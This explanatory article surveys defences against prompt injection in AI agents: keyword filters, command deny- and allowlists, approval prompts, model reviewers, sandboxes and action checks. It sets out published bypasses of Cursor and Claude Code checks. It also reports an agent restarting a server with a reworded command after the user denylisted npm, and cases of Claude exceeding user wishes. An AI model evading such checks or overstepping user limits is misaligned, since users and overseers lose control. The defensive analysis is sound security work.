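Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on, t times in all. The attacker, who does know them, can take a shortcut. If n is 77 (7 × 11), r is 2 and t is 10, the exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The attacker can replace it with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, so the key is 2⁴, or 16. In a real puzzle, t would be large enough that the filter ran out of time but small enough that the model could finish the calculation.

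The proof's three main assumptions are that nobody can solve such puzzles quickly without the secret, that the filter has much less computing time than the model, and that the model is built to look for hidden messages and obey them. A keyword filter easily meets the assumption about computing time. The assumption about the model is much less realistic, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Still, the proof shows only that no fast filter works for every possible model, so a filter might work well enough for the model a developer actually uses.

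*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a further limit on defences that wrap around a model and preserve its usefulness, but the proof doesn't cover keyword filters that block their input. It requires, among other conditions, that the defence be continuous, meaning roughly that a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in what the defence passes on. Keyword filters of this kind aren't continuous, because changing one letter can get a blocked prompt through.

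### Raising the attacker's cost

These proofs rule out certain guarantees, but a filter can still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Glukhov and colleagues accept that detectors can do this. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. A filter that stops 95% of attempts, whether or not they would have worked, multiplies that number by 20. Attackers who learn from their failures face a much smaller increase. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the four filters raised the median number of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to between 21 and 46. On GPT-5 Mini, the median changed from 58 to between 45 and 82. These figures somewhat understate the number of attempts needed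 because they leave out failed searches. But an automated attacker can easily make 82 attempts.

How much effort the filter adds for an attacker also depends on where they can practise. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test thousands of texts unobserved, while one who has to test on the live service leaves blocked inputs that the operator can investigate. An attacker who plants text on a public web page and waits for unknown agents may get no feedback when the attack fails, and is then in much the same position as an attacker who never rewrites their text.

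A developer can preserve some of a filter's value by keeping the list private and not telling senders which entry triggered it. Frequent changes to the list also force attackers to test again. These measures don't help against an attacker whose text never contained a listed phrase.

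## Checking the agent's commands before they run

An attacker can reword a notice or replace it with a drawing, but an attacker who wants to delete the user's files still needs the agent to issue a command that deletes them. A picture puzzle, an altered image like those in AgentHijack and a written order can all lead to the same command. Checking that command therefore requires no OCR or speech recognition.

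Such a check works well on two of the four sample inputs. It can stop the deletion in (a), and it raises no alarm on (d), because an agent that explains the manual page never proposes to run the command. It can't help with (c), where the false finding leads to a false report but no command. In (b) the agent clicks a button, and the click may specify only a position on the screen. An email that sends a bank statement to an attacker uses the same function as an email the user wanted. Judging these actions requires knowing what the user asked for, where the button leads or who the recipient is.

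### Many ways to delete a file

A denylist of commands is a keyword filter on the agent's output. The developer lists strings such as "rm", the Unix deletion command, and the software either blocks any command that contains one or asks the user about it. But some file-search tools can also delete the files they find, and a short script in almost any programming language can delete files too. Overwriting a file with an empty one destroys its contents without deleting the file.

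A keyword match is also a poor guide to how much harm a command would do. Deleting a folder of temporary files is routine, but the same command could erase someone's photographs if it named a different folder. Even the full command may not be enough to judge the harm. Resetting a software project to its last saved version discards any unsaved work, but is harmless if nothing has changed since. Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore checks the state of the project before such a reset, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

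Until 2025, the code editor Cursor had a denylist, a list of commands its agent was not supposed to run. *The Denylist Delusion* (Naamneh and Gold, 2025) reported four ways for a hijacked agent to run a listed command anyway, including disguising its text and putting it inside a script. Cursor compared characters, but the shell, the program that interprets commands, accepts many spellings of the same command, so every entry on the list had infinitely many unlisted equivalents. According to Naamneh and Gold, Cursor first argued that users should have written more careful lists, then said it would drop the feature in version 1.3. The researchers' employer sells protection for coding agents, so it had an interest in the result, but the flaw is easy to verify.

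The denylist could fail even without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user had put the program npm on the list because the agent kept using it to start a server. The agent then started the server again with a command that set an option before "npm". Presumably the check looked for npm only at the start of the command.

A deny rule in Claude Code still applies if the command begins by setting an option, or if the forbidden command is one part of a longer chain. But Anthropic writes in its documentation that such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The same program started in a different form may not match the rule.

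### Lists of permitted commands

With an allowlist, a command written in an unfamiliar way is either refused or sent to the user for approval, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every harmful command. Claude Code combines an allowlist with a denylist. It checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require asking the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad prohibition therefore overrides a narrower permission. One forbidden command blocks a whole chain of commands, and a chain runs without asking only if every command in it is allowed. Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval.

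An allowlist works only if the checking software interprets a command as the shell does. Public records of security flaws, known as CVE records, document several failures in Cursor and Claude Code. (NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database, and MITRE is the organisation that runs the CVE programme.)

- Before version 1.3, Cursor could run an unlisted command nested inside a permitted one, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*. Version 1.3 fixed this.
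- From version 1.3.4 until version 2.0, a flaw in the logic of Cursor's check again let unlisted commands through, as the security company HiddenLayer reported in *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution*. In its reply to HiddenLayer, Cursor recommended using its sandbox.
- Before version 2.3, Cursor ran some commands built into the shell without looking for them on the list. An attacker could use them to change settings that trusted commands rely on, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*.
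- Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad. An injected instruction could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*.
- Before version 1.0.93, Claude Code misread certain commands, so its check for read-only commands could pass one that ran arbitrary code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025).

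In the 1.0.4 case, the list itself was wrong. In most of the others, the check and the shell interpreted the same text differently, which resembles the mismatch between an OCR program and a vision model. Fixing one mismatch doesn't rule out another, as Cursor's three records show.

Claude Code stopped enforcing deny rules on chains of more than 50 commands because a limit meant to save processing cut the check short, according to Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that the affected versions could fall back to a general request for approval, and that Anthropic has since released a fix.

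The cost of an allowlist is interruption, and users respond by widening the list. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule of their own. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command at all and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)

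### Asking the user

User approval has an advantage over any list, because users know what they asked for. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see. Most commands are safe, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

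The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an alternative product to promote. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands. People do seem to read when a question is worth their attention, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

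### Letting a model review commands

The alternative that Anthropic was promoting is auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands in the user's place. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, and Claude may edit files inside the project without a review.
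2. For the remaining actions, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If that decision is to block, the reviewer considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.

The reviewer evaluates a command by what it would do rather than how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates what the script does, which addresses a weakness of Cursor's old denylist. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly.

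On 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff, the quick decision alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

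How many attacks such a review prevents depends on the model it protects. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. A similar review mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, preventing about two thirds of the successful attacks. The attackers had developed their prompt injections against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to either reviewer.

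Cursor's *Run Modes* also recommends a mode, introduced in May 2026, that runs permitted commands immediately, confines others to a sandbox where possible and sends the rest to a small model for review. The page warns that the model can wrongly allow or block commands. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that Cursor changed its documentation in June to describe both the allowlist and the model as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

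### Restricting what a command can reach

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce an agent's permissions to what it can access and when it must ask first. Command lists, approval and automatic review mostly determine when it must ask. Restricting what the agent can access still works if all three fail.

The simplest restriction is to withhold a tool. If a developer forbids the whole command-line tool in Claude Code, the software removes it, so the model can't call it. A developer can also give the agent an account that can read a database but not change it. Either way, the agent can't do legitimate work that needs the missing rights, and somebody has to decide in advance which rights each task needs.

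A sandbox is more flexible, because it lets the agent run commands but limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that in Claude Code, the operating system enforces these limits on each command and every program it starts. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the current project folder, and it needs approval before it contacts a new internet domain. A planted order to delete the user's photographs would fail in this sandbox however the attacker worded or disguised it, if the photographs were outside the project folder.

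Files inside the project are still at risk, and one of the sandbox's two modes lets commands change them without the user's approval. By default, commands can also read almost every file on the computer, including those that contain login keys, so preventing a leak depends on the network limits. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can let commands send stolen data out. Cursor's default list of permitted domains includes github.com because programmers constantly need it.

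Sandboxes also interfere with ordinary work. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and some common tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although an administrator can change this. When Cursor replaced its allowlist with a sandbox, a user complained in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that they could no longer control when the agent asked for permission.

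A sandbox can have flaws too. In Claude Code's sandbox, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic instead allowed all of it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025.

The gap is larger for agents that work through the screen. Claude Code's sandbox covers only typed commands and the programs they start. When Claude opens applications and clicks, it acts on the user's real desktop, and the main control is the user's approval for each application.

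### Comparing each action with the user's task

DeAction is a check for clicks and keystrokes as well as commands. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, designed it to ask whether an action serves the user's request instead of whether it is on a list. Before each action, a language model receives the request, the current screenshot, a short summary of earlier steps and the proposed action. If the action is plainly a normal step in the task, such as opening the email program to send an email, it goes ahead. Otherwise the model examines it in four steps:

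1. It looks for planted instructions in the screenshot.
2. It works out what the click or keystroke means on this screen.
3. It predicts the consequences.
4. It decides whether the action fits the request.

If a command fails the check, the agent receives the explanation and can propose another command, up to three times. The table shows attack success rates in percent from Ning and colleagues' tests and from Zhang and colleagues' tests with harmless-looking notices.

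| Test | Agent | Without DeAction | With DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in computer tasks (Ning and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0 | 6.0 |
| | OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| | OpenCUA-72B | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| Fixed notices (Zhang and colleagues) | Browser use | 89.3 | 70.4 |
| | Computer use | 92.0 | 60.9 |
| Rewritten notices (Zhang and colleagues) | Browser use | Not reported | 74.1 |
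| | Computer use | Not reported | 88.3 |

The first three rows are strong evidence for checking actions. Ning and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, which checks the input instead, on OpenCUA-72B. With the same language model doing the checking, it reduced the success rate only from 32% to 26%.

There are at least two possible reasons why DeAction did much worse on the harmless-looking notices. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas the original tests used GPT-5.1 Instant. The notices were also harder to judge. Signing in again after a session expires is a plausible step in almost any task on a website, and DeAction can't see where the button leads. It mostly stopped clicks on offers of notifications and browser extensions, which have nothing to do with the task. When the attacker could rewrite the notices, 43.3% of the attacks that asked for authorisation still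 succeeded against the browser-use agent. The overall rate implies that about 90% of the attacks using downloads and sign-in pages, taken together, succeeded.

DeAction also raised many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent 60 times on harmless pages, half of them with an ordinary cookie banner. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 runs with the browser-use agent and in 5 with the computer-use agent. The detectors that examine the page itself raised none. An alarm ended the run in this test, but in the original design the agent has to try again. That may be why Ning and colleagues found that DeAction hardly reduced performance on harmless tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 40.7% of them with DeAction and 42.9% without, and the other two agents did slightly better with it. The check took an average of 7.2 seconds per step, a quarter of the total time.

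### The case for fixed limits

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no reviewer that learns from examples can guarantee security. A model receives its instructions and the attacker's text in one stream. Any rule that separates the two by their content can fail, because the attacker can write text that imitates whatever the rule treats as trustworthy. Keyword filters and language models used as guards share this weakness. Bhattarai and Vu accept that both can reduce successful attacks, but they want a separate component to record where each piece of text came from and decide which actions the agent may take.

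This argument shows that a learned defence can fail, but not how often it will. Bhattarai and Vu reply that an attack success rate of 5% is not reassuring when one success can leak a password. Their reply is weaker for a model that resisted all 720 attacks, although those attacks were not adaptive.

Their design starts with the strict check described earlier, in which the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of actions and a program without a language model allows or denies each one. It adds two measures:

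- Every piece of information has a label, such as "untrusted", "internal" or "confidential". Confidential material can't go into an email unless someone has explicitly released it.
- The component that reads outside material can propose actions but not carry them out. A second component carries them out and never sees the original material.

Suppose a PDF contains a hidden instruction for an assistant to email the user's private login key to a stranger. The component that reads the PDF may follow the instruction and propose the email, but the program blocks it because the key is confidential, even if nobody has recognised the attack.

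Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem that if the program is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the two conditions, which are hard to meet, as the flaws in Cursor and Claude Code show. A fixed vocabulary of actions should make them easier to meet, because an action such as "delete this file from the project folder" has one form and the program doesn't have to understand the whole shell language.

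The drawback is that the agent can't run arbitrary commands, the ability that makes a coding agent useful. Bhattarai and Vu regard the restriction as a benefit and say that developers can add whatever actions they need. But each added action needs its own rules, and one that runs any script would bring back the original problem. One of their sample rules requires an agent that has just read untrusted material to get the user's confirmation before opening anything confidential. An email assistant opens confidential messages after reading untrusted ones all day, so its user would soon face the same constant requests that led Claude Code's users to approve nearly everything.

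Bhattarai and Vu aim for their design to block fewer than 5% of harmless actions, cause less than a 10% drop in completed tasks, and typically decide in under 50 milliseconds. They haven't yet measured whether it meets these targets. The design also doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions. For example, if the assistant is allowed to send email, an attacker can still get it to send a misleading one.

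### Where a keyword check still fits

A short list of dangerous commands is useful for deciding when to ask for approval. Claude Code always asks before running a plainly written command to delete the home folder or another critical location, and Anthropic states that no allow rule can waive this. Even the mode that skips nearly all other requests asks before deleting the home folder or the entire file system. Cursor has a similar setting that prevents the agent from deleting files automatically. These checks are easy to evade on purpose, but they suit an agent that makes a mistake, because it has no reason to disguise the command. The prompts are also rare enough that the user may read them.

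A list can also serve as a first check that takes little compute. In auto mode, Claude Code applies its fixed rules before it consults the reviewing model, so a deny rule blocks a matching command without a call to the model. An unmatched command isn't necessarily safe, so it should still go to the reviewer or the sandbox.

Denylist matches are worth recording even when another layer would have stopped the command. If an agent asked to summarise a web page tries to delete the home folder, the sandbox may prevent the damage, but the attempt suggests that the page contains an attack. Claude Code already stops relying on automatic review and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Those blocks come from the reviewing model, but a developer could count denylist matches in the same way.
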